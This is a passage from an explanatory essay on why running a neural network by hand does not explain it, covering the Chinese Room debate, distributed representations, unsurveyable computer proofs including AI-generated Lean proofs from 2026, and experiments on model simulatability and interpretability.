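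They described a network as a device that turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another, with its weights determining which output goes with which input. They remarked in passing that training can give a network a function that its trainers are "unable to specify", provided they have enough examples of it. That remark is more relevant to the operator than the dispute about the gym, because people who train a network may never have been able to say what rule they wanted, unlike the people who wrote Searle's rulebook.

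The Churchlands also answered the original room with a parody. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who tests this by waving a bar magnet up and down in a dark room. Under Maxwell's theory the magnet should give off waves of the same kind as light, but the room stays pitch-black, so the critic wrongly concludes that electric and magnetic forces can't be enough for light. The magnet does give off waves, but it moves about a million billion times too slowly for anyone to see them. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that his room contains no understanding of Chinese, but they denied that he could tell from how the room looks to us that no program could ever produce understanding.

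Searle objected that light has a physical explanation "right down to the ground", whereas symbols as such have no physical powers except to set off the next step of a program. He added that the man in the room might decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, and a woman at the window might take them for stock-market predictions. He argued that nothing in the symbols themselves would make either reading wrong.

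The parody works against an argument from appearances, though it gives no reason to expect a machine to understand. It also applies to explanation, because an operator who sees no reason for the answer in the trace has not shown that there is none. Searle's chess player is less of a problem for explanation than for meaning, since reading the counting network's hidden units as chess moves would not help anyone predict its output.

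Jack Copeland thought both of Searle's arguments about networks were invalid. In *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, Copeland (1993) charged Searle with reasoning from the parts to the whole. If Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, it does not follow that his company never has. Copeland pictured the players in the gym handing each other green tokens for positive weights and red ones for negative weights. When a trainer shouts instructions, the players change their lists of whom to give tokens to. None of them would learn Chinese this way, but that leaves open whether the whole arrangement could. Copeland claimed only that Searle had given no valid argument against it.

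Copeland also argued that a gym that understands nothing is poor evidence that the network it simulates understands nothing, because a simulation can lack the powers of the thing it simulates. Searle often made the same point about simulations, saying that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Copeland allowed one exception, because an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. But he didn't believe that people with tokens could ever exactly copy a network of the necessary size.

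This doubt has less force for networks that run on digital computers, as today's do. Their weights and activations have a limited number of digits, so a person who does the same arithmetic with the same rounding carries out the same computation, but far more slowly. An inexact copy therefore can't explain why the operator doesn't see how the network reached its answer.

### Chalmers on the two levels

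The Churchlands also argued briefly that Searle's argument doesn't threaten neural networks, because it targets machines that manipulate symbols by rules and networks do not work that way. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) also thought that networks could escape Searle's argument, but he rejected this sort of shortcut. "Symbol" can mean any item that a system computes on, such as a 0 or a 1, or an item that stands for something. Networks manipulate symbols in the first sense, and most of them ran as programs on ordinary computers, so Searle's argument does apply to them. Chalmers asked what happens to Searle's argument when the items computed on are not the items that carry meaning.

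In a symbolic program, the items that the program manipulates are also the ones that are supposed to represent things. A typical AI program of the time, written in LISP, works on indivisible items with names like ELEPHANT, which is supposed to stand for elephants. But nothing inside that item has anything to do with elephants, and the program would run just as well if the programmer had called it APPLE throughout. Chalmers took the intuition behind the Chinese Room to be that moving such items around does not give them meaning.

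A network with distributed representations computes on single units and weights, but any meaning is in patterns over many units. If Searle's argument is about the units, it proves only that a single unit means nothing, which no connectionist had denied. Chalmers said the argument fails for patterns, because a pattern has an internal structure that affects how the network behaves. If someone swapped the patterns for "elephant" and "dog", the network would stop working properly, and changing the weights to compensate would disrupt its other patterns. Similar things also have similar patterns, which lets the network treat a new example much like the old ones it resembles.

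The computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of, say, eight zeros and ones. Chalmers did not count these digits as internal structure, because the program always moves them as a block and any other eight would do. By contrast, each unit in a pattern has its own effect on what happens next. The difference does not depend on hardware, since a network with one unit per concept counts as symbolic by this test even though it consists of units and weights.

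Searle could still insist that rule-following never produces meaning at any level. Chalmers answered that brains also follow rules, the laws of physics, and still contain meaningful thoughts. He suggested a narrower principle, that manipulating items by rules is never enough to give those same items meaning. This principle fits the man with his Chinese characters but allows for meaning at a higher level in brains and networks. Searle would not have accepted the example of the brain, because he had argued in his 1990 article that brains produce thoughts through their particular biochemistry, as stomachs digest food, and not just by running a formal program.

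Chalmers also considered how a defender of symbolic programs might respond. He argued that connecting the symbol ELEPHANT to a camera that detects elephants would not help, because Searle was asking about the kind of meaning thoughts would have even in a brain kept alive in a vat. Building longer expressions, such as (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT), adds structure, but that structure does not make the expression about elephants rather than apples. He saw more promise in the idea that items get their meaning from how they interact across the whole program.

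That idea narrows the gap between programs and networks. Renumbering a network's hidden units, and moving the weights along with them, changes the lists of numbers but not the outputs. So a particular list is no more tied to elephants than the name ELEPHANT is. The renumbering preserves how the patterns compare with one another and how the weights act on them. Chalmers didn't claim to have shown that networks understand anything, and he called the emergence of meaning from rules a mystery in both machines and brains.

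### Reading the two kinds of trace

Chalmers's distinction is useful to an operator whether or not it defeats Searle. A person who runs a symbolic program by hand handles its meaningful items one by one, but in a distributed network those items are patterns across many units. The patterns are somewhere in the trace, but the operator never handles a whole one because each step concerns a single unit or weight.

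Here is an invented trace of a simple program about restaurants, for the story of the burned hamburger. Beside it are the same trace with codes in place of names and a few lines from a network's trace. (Some units use a rule other than ReLU and can have negative activations.)

| Program with names | Program with codes | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RESTAURANT = YES | G0412 = G0007 | unit 1: 0.37 |
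| FOOD = BURNED | G0077 = G0951 | unit 2: −1.2 |
| PAY = NO | G0230 = G0008 | unit 3: 0.05 |
| TIP = NO | G0231 = G0008 | unit 4: 2.1 |
| FOOD = BURNED and PAY = NO, so EAT = NO | G0077 = G0951 and G0230 = G0008, so G0509 = G0008 | unit 5: 0.37 × 0.8 + (−1.2) × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 1.4 + 2.1 × (−0.3) = 0.336 |

An operator with the left-hand column can say why the program answered that the man did not eat: the food was burned and he didn't pay. With the network's column, on the right, the operator can say only that the arithmetic produced that answer. But the middle column comes from the same program as the left one, and at first sight it is hardly clearer than the network's.

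The computer scientist Drew McDermott had recommended this kind of renaming long before, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), to stop his colleagues from being misled by their own vocabulary. In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he warned that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the entry "looks much more dubious".

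McDermott's test suggests that the left-hand column is clear partly because readers supply knowledge of restaurants that the program lacks. The names can also be wrong. If the program sets TIP to YES whenever a story contains the word "waitress", an operator who trusts the name will mispredict its answers. Accurate names help with prediction, but somebody has to check them against what the program does.

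The operator could still learn what the codes mean by comparing stories. Suppose the operator runs another story in which the man pays but still leaves no tip. Among the top four lines, only G0230 changes, from G0008 to G0007, so G0230 has to do with paying. A few dozen such stories would be enough to build a glossary for a small program, and the glossary would work for new stories because each code has only one meaning. The programmer could also give the operator a glossary.

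The same method works poorly on a distributed representation, even a tiny one. Suppose a network uses two units to represent whether the customer is angry (A) and whether he left without paying (U), where A and U are each 1 if true and 0 if not. One unit holds A + U and the other holds A − U.

| Customer | A + U | A − U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, pays | 0 | 0 |
| Angry, pays | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, doesn't pay | 1 | −1 |
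| Angry, doesn't pay | 2 | 0 |

A change in either fact changes both units. A 0 in the right-hand unit can mean that both facts are true or that neither is, and calling that unit ANGER would be misleading for two of the four customers. The two activations together still determine both facts, since half their sum gives A and half their difference gives U. But no step of the run calculates these combinations, so the operator has to find them before there is anything to name.

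If the network had one unit for anger and one for not paying, its trace would still consist of numbers but would be as easy to decode as the program's. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that using a single unit for each thing gives a theorist a "handle" and makes it easier to know what the parts stand for, but they warned that the feeling of understanding a hand-built network is often illusory. Psychologists kept arguing about the trade-off, and Goldsmith (1998) was still discussing whether they should give up distributed models for "more transparent localist versions", with one unit per concept.

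A program with ten million rules would be hard to explain even if every name in it were accurate. The operator could read each line but would have to find the few that decided the answer among millions that did not. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, argued that nobody could reasonably establish that a program for a whole human mind was correct and complete. Size also makes networks hard to explain, but it can't be the only reason, since ARC could not explain most of the hidden units in a network with only 432 weights.

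Labels account for most of the difference that readers first notice between a restaurant program's trace and a network's. With the labels removed, as in McDermott's renaming, the program looks nearly as opaque as the network, but an analyst can recover the lost meanings if the program is of modest size. A larger number of rules makes both kinds of trace harder to follow and does little to distinguish them, except that trained networks tend to be much larger. Most of the remaining difference comes from distributed representation, because an analyst must discover which combinations of units to name. Training makes this harder because nobody chose the combinations, so nobody can list what they mean.

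In a large network the combinations may not even stay fixed. In Smolensky's example, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee in a cup, because it includes features like "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough for the network to treat them alike, but an entry for "coffee" in the analyst's glossary would have to cover all of them.

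How much of this applies to a network depends on how distributed its representations are. Findings from 2026 suggest that single neurons in language models often have one main role, which would make them more like code words that a reader still needs a glossary to understand.

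## Calculations that can be checked but not taken in (1976 to 2026)

As with trained networks, a person can follow some other calculations step by step without seeing the reason for the result. Mathematicians ran into this problem in 1976 with a computer program that people had written themselves. Mathematicians usually want a proof to show them why a theorem is true as well as that it is true, but a proof supplied by a computer may show them only that it is true.

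### The four-color theorem

According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

Their argument starts from the smallest map that would need five colors, if there were one. Suppose it contained a country with only three neighbors. Merging that country into one of its neighbors would give a smaller map, for which four colors are enough. When the country is restored, its three neighbors use at most three colors, so a fourth is free for it, and the whole map needs only four colors. The smallest five-color map therefore can't contain a country with three neighbors. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

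Appel and Haken listed more than 1,400 arrangements and showed that the smallest five-color map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a program to show that every arrangement on the list is reducible, so no such map exists. Some of the arrangements lie inside a ring of 14 countries. There are 199,291 essentially different ways to color such a ring with four colors, and the program had to deal with all of them.

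The outline of this proof takes a few minutes to learn, but the computer's part can't be summarized that way. The argument about three neighbors gives a reason, which also lets a reader see that the argument would fail for three colors, because the neighbors might use up all three. For most of the larger arrangements, the only known reason is that each case works when checked.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and verify it from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed their idea of proof, because their belief now rested partly on evidence that a machine worked properly. He compared them to Martians who trust a brilliant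 colleague named Simon. At first the others can follow Simon's proofs. Later his proofs become too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians accept "Simon says" as grounds for a theorem. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, and has no bearing on whether it is one. The history of the four color theorem supports him. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof was short enough for any mathematician to read, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found a mistake in its treatment of countries with five neighbors. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the computer proof that the proof-checking program Coq could verify down to the rules of logic. This removed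 most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem is true, but it did not provide a shorter reason for the 1,400 cases. Tymoczko had used the word "surveyable" to cover both the need to be sure of the theorem and the need for a shorter reason.

### One line that implies all of logic

People designed the calculation for the four-color theorem, but in a much shorter example from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, a computer found the whole argument.

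The logic of true and false statements needs only one operation, NAND. The expression p · q is false if p and q are both true, and true otherwise. In Wolfram's *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), he recounts how he searched for the simplest axiom from which every law of this logic follows. No axiom with four or fewer NANDs worked. Fourteen candidates with five looked possible but failed further tests. There were 288,684 with six, and on January 29, 2000, his computer displayed the 25 that had got furthest. Two of them turned out to be enough for all of logic, including this one:

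((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r

It is easy to explain why the equation is true of NAND. If r is false, both halves of the left-hand side are true, so their NAND is false, like r. If r is true, the first half amounts to "p and q" and the second to "not p". Those can't both be true, so their NAND is true, like r.

It is much harder to show that every other law of logic follows from this line alone, using only substitution of one expression for another and not the meaning of the dot. Wolfram's program did this by deriving three axioms that the logician Henry Sheffer published in 1913. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram puts the derivation at 307 steps, or about 30 pages, with intermediate equations of up to 60 symbols. Just reaching p · q = q · p takes 104 steps. At five minutes a step, a person could check all 307 in about 26 hours.

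Yet Wolfram reports that in 25 years nobody, including him, has made much progress in understanding the proof. He recognizes only one of its main intermediate results, the equation p · q = q · p. The others don't seem to match anything in the mathematical literature, and it isn't clear why the proof goes through them. Early in the derivation, one round of substitutions yields 31,431 new equations, of which the proof uses 13. A reader can verify each of the 13, but the only reason to pick them is that they turn out to lead to the goal.

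Wolfram counts a proof as understood, roughly, when a person can "follow and reproduce" it, perhaps with a moment of insight on the way. He allows that someone could memorize the proof in named chunks, but sees little point in that unless the chunks connect to ideas that are useful elsewhere. He leaves open whether a better account exists. The proof may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no route to the result is much shorter than the steps themselves, or a theory nobody has thought of yet might make the result obvious. Twenty-five years without progress show that such a theory is hard to find, but not that none exists.

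### Two meanings of "opaque"

Philosophers of science call calculations like these epistemically opaque. Paul Humphreys introduced the term in 2004 for computer simulations in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification", as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) recount in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Under a later, more general definition, a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant steps. Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz have applied the idea to deep neural networks, whose computations no human can follow in a reasonable time.

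Eric Winsberg uses the term more broadly. He calls climate models opaque to some degree because the people who make and use them do not always fully understand which features account for their successes and failures. He is concerned with why a model works, regardless of how many steps it takes.

A calculation can be opaque in one sense but not the other. Wolfram's proof is opaque in Winsberg's sense, but not in Humphreys's, to someone who has spent 26 hours checking it. The same was true of the six-weight counting network for an operator who had run its four cases but had not yet done the algebra. Long multiplication of two thousand-digit numbers is opaque only in Humphreys's sense. It takes a million single-digit multiplications, or more than eleven days at one a second without a break. Nobody is going to follow them all, but a person who learned the method at school knows why it gives the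 right answer. A large language model is opaque in both senses, and a faster operator would help only with the kind of opacity Humphreys describes.

People can trust a result without understanding how it was produced. Doboszewski and Elder discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes from sparse and noisy data. The analysis is slow. The team published its first image in 2019 from observations made in 2017. A neural network could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder would accept an opaque one, and see little need to make it explainable, wherever other methods can independently check its results. They are more worried about existing simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, because researchers have a limited understanding of these simulations and a network that depended on them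 would have the same problem.

That policy is sensible for someone who wants an accurate picture of a black hole. The Martians follow the same policy toward Simon, but with less careful records. A good record is a reason to believe the next answer if the next case resembles the earlier ones. The counting and difference networks had identical records on four cases but gave different answers on the fifth.

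### Proofs by AI in 2026

By the fall of 2026, AI models were producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. Many came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

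Even when Lean has checked a proof, a person still has to read and understand the statement it proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. For positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any power n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. A short Lean version that leaves out "positive" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it can't detect that the statement isn't the one its author meant.

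Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was the right one was that Axiom's code proves it. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, he counted around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had never said it did.

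Understanding can follow a proof quickly, as it did for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1 by adding up terms, each the product of at most d bits. The conjecture says that if a formula's value varies appreciably from one string to another, some single bit has a noticeable influence on it, however long the string is. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup found the proof with a non-public Anthropic model. The proof guarantees a bit with influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

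The conjecture matters because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading T bits is a formula of this kind, with d at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until no bit matters much. By then the chance of a "yes" is nearly settled. So if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer on most inputs.

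Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out this consequence long before anyone could prove the conjecture. When the proof came, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had already gone through and understood it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had also written an exposition. Aaronson could therefore explain what the theorem implies and had good grounds for believing it, but he could not yet explain why it is true.

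Twelve days later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person 33 years to read at a line a minute without stopping. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day, but that Alpöge released no paper for people to read. The written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

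If he is right, much of the difficulty may come from padding, which somebody can remove. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this would probably take years. The earlier cases don't support a firm forecast. Experts had understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof by the time the public heard of it, but Wolfram's is still not understood after a quarter of a century, even though it is a tiny fraction of the length.

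Some mathematicians now ask authors to show that they understand their own papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, requires each paper for 2027 to have a video in which an author presents it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the videos are needed because AI tools have made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee expects that such authors could not explain their result well or identify natural next directions. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years.

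Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video lasts 20 to 30 minutes and must reflect the authors' own understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare it, but one of them must speak, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule should catch authors who can't explain their proof at all. It is less suited to catching those who have memorized a good explanation, because nobody can interrupt a recording to test whether they can use that explanation, for example by asking what would happen if one assumption were weaker.

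### Stepping through a model

Simulatability is machine learning's version of surveyability. Lipton did not set a limit on the "reasonable" time for stepping through a model, but he thought human thinking is so limited that people could disagree about the limit by only a few orders of magnitude. Most large models are far outside that range.

This standard doesn't match the usual division between readable rules and unreadable networks. Lipton wrote that long rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than fairly compact neural networks. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A tree that is 20 questions deep, with every branch full, has more than a million possible endings. A person can follow one input through it in a minute or two but can't take in the whole tree. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested that simulatability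 may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single run.

Lipton treated decomposability, which means that each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, as a separate property. A program with ten million accurate rules about restaurants has it, though nobody can step through the whole program. A person can run the network whose two units hold A + U and A − U in seconds, but neither unit means anything simple. Even a weight with a plain label can mislead. In his example of a formula for the risk of flu, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age or a weak immune system.

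Experiments can test whether stepping through a model helps people predict its output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online for *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum converted to a probability. The inputs were meaningless numbers, so outside knowledge was no help. Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no output for one input, with instructions for every multiplication and addition. Then they saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the new output. Their earlier calculations were still on the screen, but there were no blanks for redoing them.

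| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the figures overstate how many participants worked out the answers. If everyone who failed to work out the network's first output guessed, only about 182 of the 556 people who answered correctly had worked it out. On the changed input, the network results were not significantly better than guessing after a correction for the number of tests in the study.

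One example from Slack and colleagues shows how participants could have answered the question about a changed input without redoing the arithmetic. With inputs of −85 and −17, the totals in the network's second hidden layer are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06. ReLU turns all three into zero, which leaves only a constant of −4.78, and the answer is "No". The first input is then changed to −89. The total of −0.83 can't change, because all its weights are zero, and the other two are so far below zero that such a small change could hardly bring them above it. So the answer is still "No". Everything needed for this reasoning was on the screen, but participants had been told only to multiply and add.

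Of the people who got the network's first output right, 61% also got the changed case right, compared with 43% of those who got the first output wrong. Stepping through the calculation may have helped a little, though people who are careful with one calculation are probably careful with the next. With the decision tree, the figures were 83% and 59%. A tree's trace is closer to a reason than a column of products is, because it lists the questions that decided the answer, and a participant can see immediately whether the changed number matters to any of them.

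### Spotting a model's mistakes

People who can predict a model don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some were told that the model used two facts about each apartment, and others that it used eight. Some saw its formula, and others only its output. The researchers made every version give the same prices, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

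Ten of the twelve apartments in the first experiment were ordinary. The last two were odd (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model's prices for them were badly off. Participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the price the model would give. But they did not follow its advice more closely when the advice was good. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the odd apartments than people who saw none. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

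In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage did not appear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that pointed out the odd apartments. Seeing the formula put participants at a disadvantage only when they did not get the message. So the harm seems to depend on where people direct their attention, which a designer can influence.

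To notice that the model's price is wrong, a person also has to know something about apartments, because the formula gives only the model's price, not what the apartment is worth. The formula could still have helped participants foresee that a model with two inputs would misprice an apartment with a strange layout, but many of them evidently did not use it that way.

Short formulas had no clear benefit in a different task either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that showing fewer features helped people pick the more accurate of two models. Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, did find a link between how interpretable people found a system and how well they performed. They asked 205 online workers to identify web links from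 coordinated misinformation campaigns with the help of an automated system. Those who called the system interpretable did better, but they also tended to be better at mathematics and more confident in it, so their ability may explain both the rating and the score. Some researchers still rely on ratings. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer, users rated the usefulness of raw rules, a chart and a list of percentages. Their opinions can help a designer choose a layout, but we can't tell from them whether a reader would catch a wrong estimate.

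### Simulating a decision and simulating a theory

Matthew Barnett objected to simulatability for a different reason in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. A person who can step through a model's procedure in reasonable time and reach the same decisions can perform as well as the model, so a simulatable model can be at most as capable as a human. Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. People understand the method well, but they can't match a strong program by running the search in their heads, as they could if it were simulatable.

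The objection is right about strong game programs, but the amount of work matters more than the program's capability. Simple formulas have long outperformed human judgment in many fields, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note, and a person can work out a two-fact formula in seconds, though they match its performance only by using it. Tree search takes too much work to do by hand, as does thousand-digit multiplication. People understand both procedures, though they could never carry either out in reasonable time, so simulatability isn't necessary for understanding. The operator's surprise at (0.5, 0.5) had already suggested that it isn't sufficient.

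Barnett distinguished two kinds of simulatability. An algorithm has decision simulatability if a person can step through it and get the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours, give back all the material, and then operate it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Nobody can memorize millions of weights in a few hours, so a person could pass the second test for a large network only by finding out how it makes its decisions. Tree search passes this test, but an ordinary large network fails it.

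This is close to Wolfram's "follow and reproduce", and it distinguishes well between the earlier examples. A mathematician could learn Appel and Haken's method in hours or days and write a new program to test arrangements for reducibility, without remembering any of the 199,291 colorings. Nobody could reproduce Wolfram's 307 steps without memorizing them.

The test's weakness is that people can pass it by rote. Anyone can memorize the six weights of the counting network and run it on blank paper without knowing that it counts. Searle's man, who had memorized the entire rulebook, would also pass. The test works only if the system is too big to memorize, because then the person has to find a shorter description. For a small system, it is better to ask the person to predict what the system will do without running it. Researchers apply much the same idea to single neurons when they score a description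 of a neuron by how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

Large networks don't come with a short description, and Barnett expected extracting one to be very hard in general. He discusses a method by Mike Wu and colleagues that instead penalizes a network during training if a decision tree needs many questions to imitate it. The resulting networks performed competitively, and much better than plain decision trees, though the penalty nearly doubled the training time. A person who learns the tree gets a rough idea of how the network decides. Where the tree and the network disagree, that person will mispredict the network's answer, and the tree doesn't show where this happens.

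Even a complete theory of a procedure can leave a particular decision unexplained. Someone who knows tree search can say how a chess program chooses its moves, and can foresee that it may miss a winning line that its trial continuations rarely reach. They can also say that the program moved its knight because that move did best in the trials. But to explain what about the position made the move do well, they would have to know something about chess, which they can't learn from the search procedure because it is the same for any game.

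## What "why" asks of a trained network (2019 to 2026)

Someone who knows tree search can explain how a chess program chooses its moves, but not what made a particular knight move good. Either explanation could answer "Why did it play that move?", so a person can easily ask for one and get the other. Asking why a trained network gave an output can mean at least four things: why it gave that output and not another, what procedure its weights carry out, why training produced those weights, or whether the output is justified.

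### Four questions about one photo

Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a terrier "dog". In this invented and very simplified example, the early layers turn the pixels into two activations between 0 and 1. M is high if the photo contains a dog-like muzzle, and S is high if it contains a strap. The last layer calculates a score for each of three labels, and the highest score wins:

dog = M + 2·S
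cat = 1.2
handbag = 2.5·S

The terrier is on a leash, and the photo gives M = 0.6 and S = 0.9. "Dog" therefore scores 2.4, "cat" 1.2 and "handbag" 2.25.

The explanation for why the network output "dog" depends on which alternative we compare it with. "Dog" beat "cat" because of the leash. Without the leash, S would be 0, "dog" would score 0.6, and "cat" would win. "Dog" beat "handbag" because of the muzzle, without which it would score only 1.8 and lose to "handbag". Philosophers call such explanations contrastive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists them among several kinds of explanation, including explanations of what a part is for and how a mechanism works.

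The question about the procedure covers every photo. This classifier adds the evidence for a muzzle to twice the evidence for a strap, and it answers "dog" only when there is some of each. A person who knows this can predict that it will label a cat on a leash a handbag, and that it will label every dog a cat if there is no strap in the picture, because even the clearest muzzle scores only 1.

Why training produced these weights is a question about the past. Perhaps every dog in the training photos wore a leash and no cat did, so raising the weight on S reduced the error. If somebody had instead typed in the same numbers by hand, the procedure would be identical, but the explanation of its origin would be different.

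Whether the answer is justified is a separate question. The photo does show a dog, and the classifier may have an excellent record on similar photos. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, asks for more than a good record. He wants to know whether a system labels an image "cat" because of cat-related pixels or for a reason the relevant experts would reject. One of his examples is a network that sorts medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information accidentally left in the image. By this standard, the classifier labels the terrier correctly but for a partly bad reason.

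A trace helps with some of these questions much more than others. It contains the three scores, so an operator can see that "dog" won and by how much. To find out what would have happened without the leash, the operator has to run a second case or reason about the weights. Nothing in the trace identifies S as a strap. One trace is also only a single example of the procedure, and it doesn't show why training produced these weights. Training has its own trace, the record of every adjustment to every weight, which would take far longer to write out. As for justification, the trace shows that the arithmetic is correct, which is a reason to believe that this network outputs "dog" for these pixels, but not that the animal is a dog.

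People don't always need the network's answer to be justified. Duede distinguishes using an output as a finding from using it as a hint about where to look, with an example from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a set of geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. By checking which inputs affected its accuracy most, the researchers narrowed the search to three quantities and made a conjecture about them. A proof of such a conjecture is valid whether or not anyone understands the network.

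The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a harder case. Its detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel reported in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists were considering neural networks for this job and that some of them called the change "a nightmare". Nobody can check a collision after the software has discarded it, as a mathematician can check a result.

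### Marr's levels and Creel's transparency

Two older sets of distinctions help to specify what an operator learns by running a network by hand. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out those steps.

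The counting and difference networks have the same description at Marr's computational level if the task is just the four original cases. They differ at the algorithmic level because one adds its inputs and the other compares them. A person could implement either on a chip or on paper.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, based on what people know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency is understanding how the code realizes that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

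| What a person might know | What running the dog classifier by hand supplies |
| --- | --- |
| Computational level (Marr) | Nothing. The operator may not even know that the inputs are photos |
| Algorithmic level (Marr) | The steps as arithmetic, without "muzzle" or "strap" |
| Implementation level (Marr) | How pencil and paper carry out the steps, but not how a chip does |
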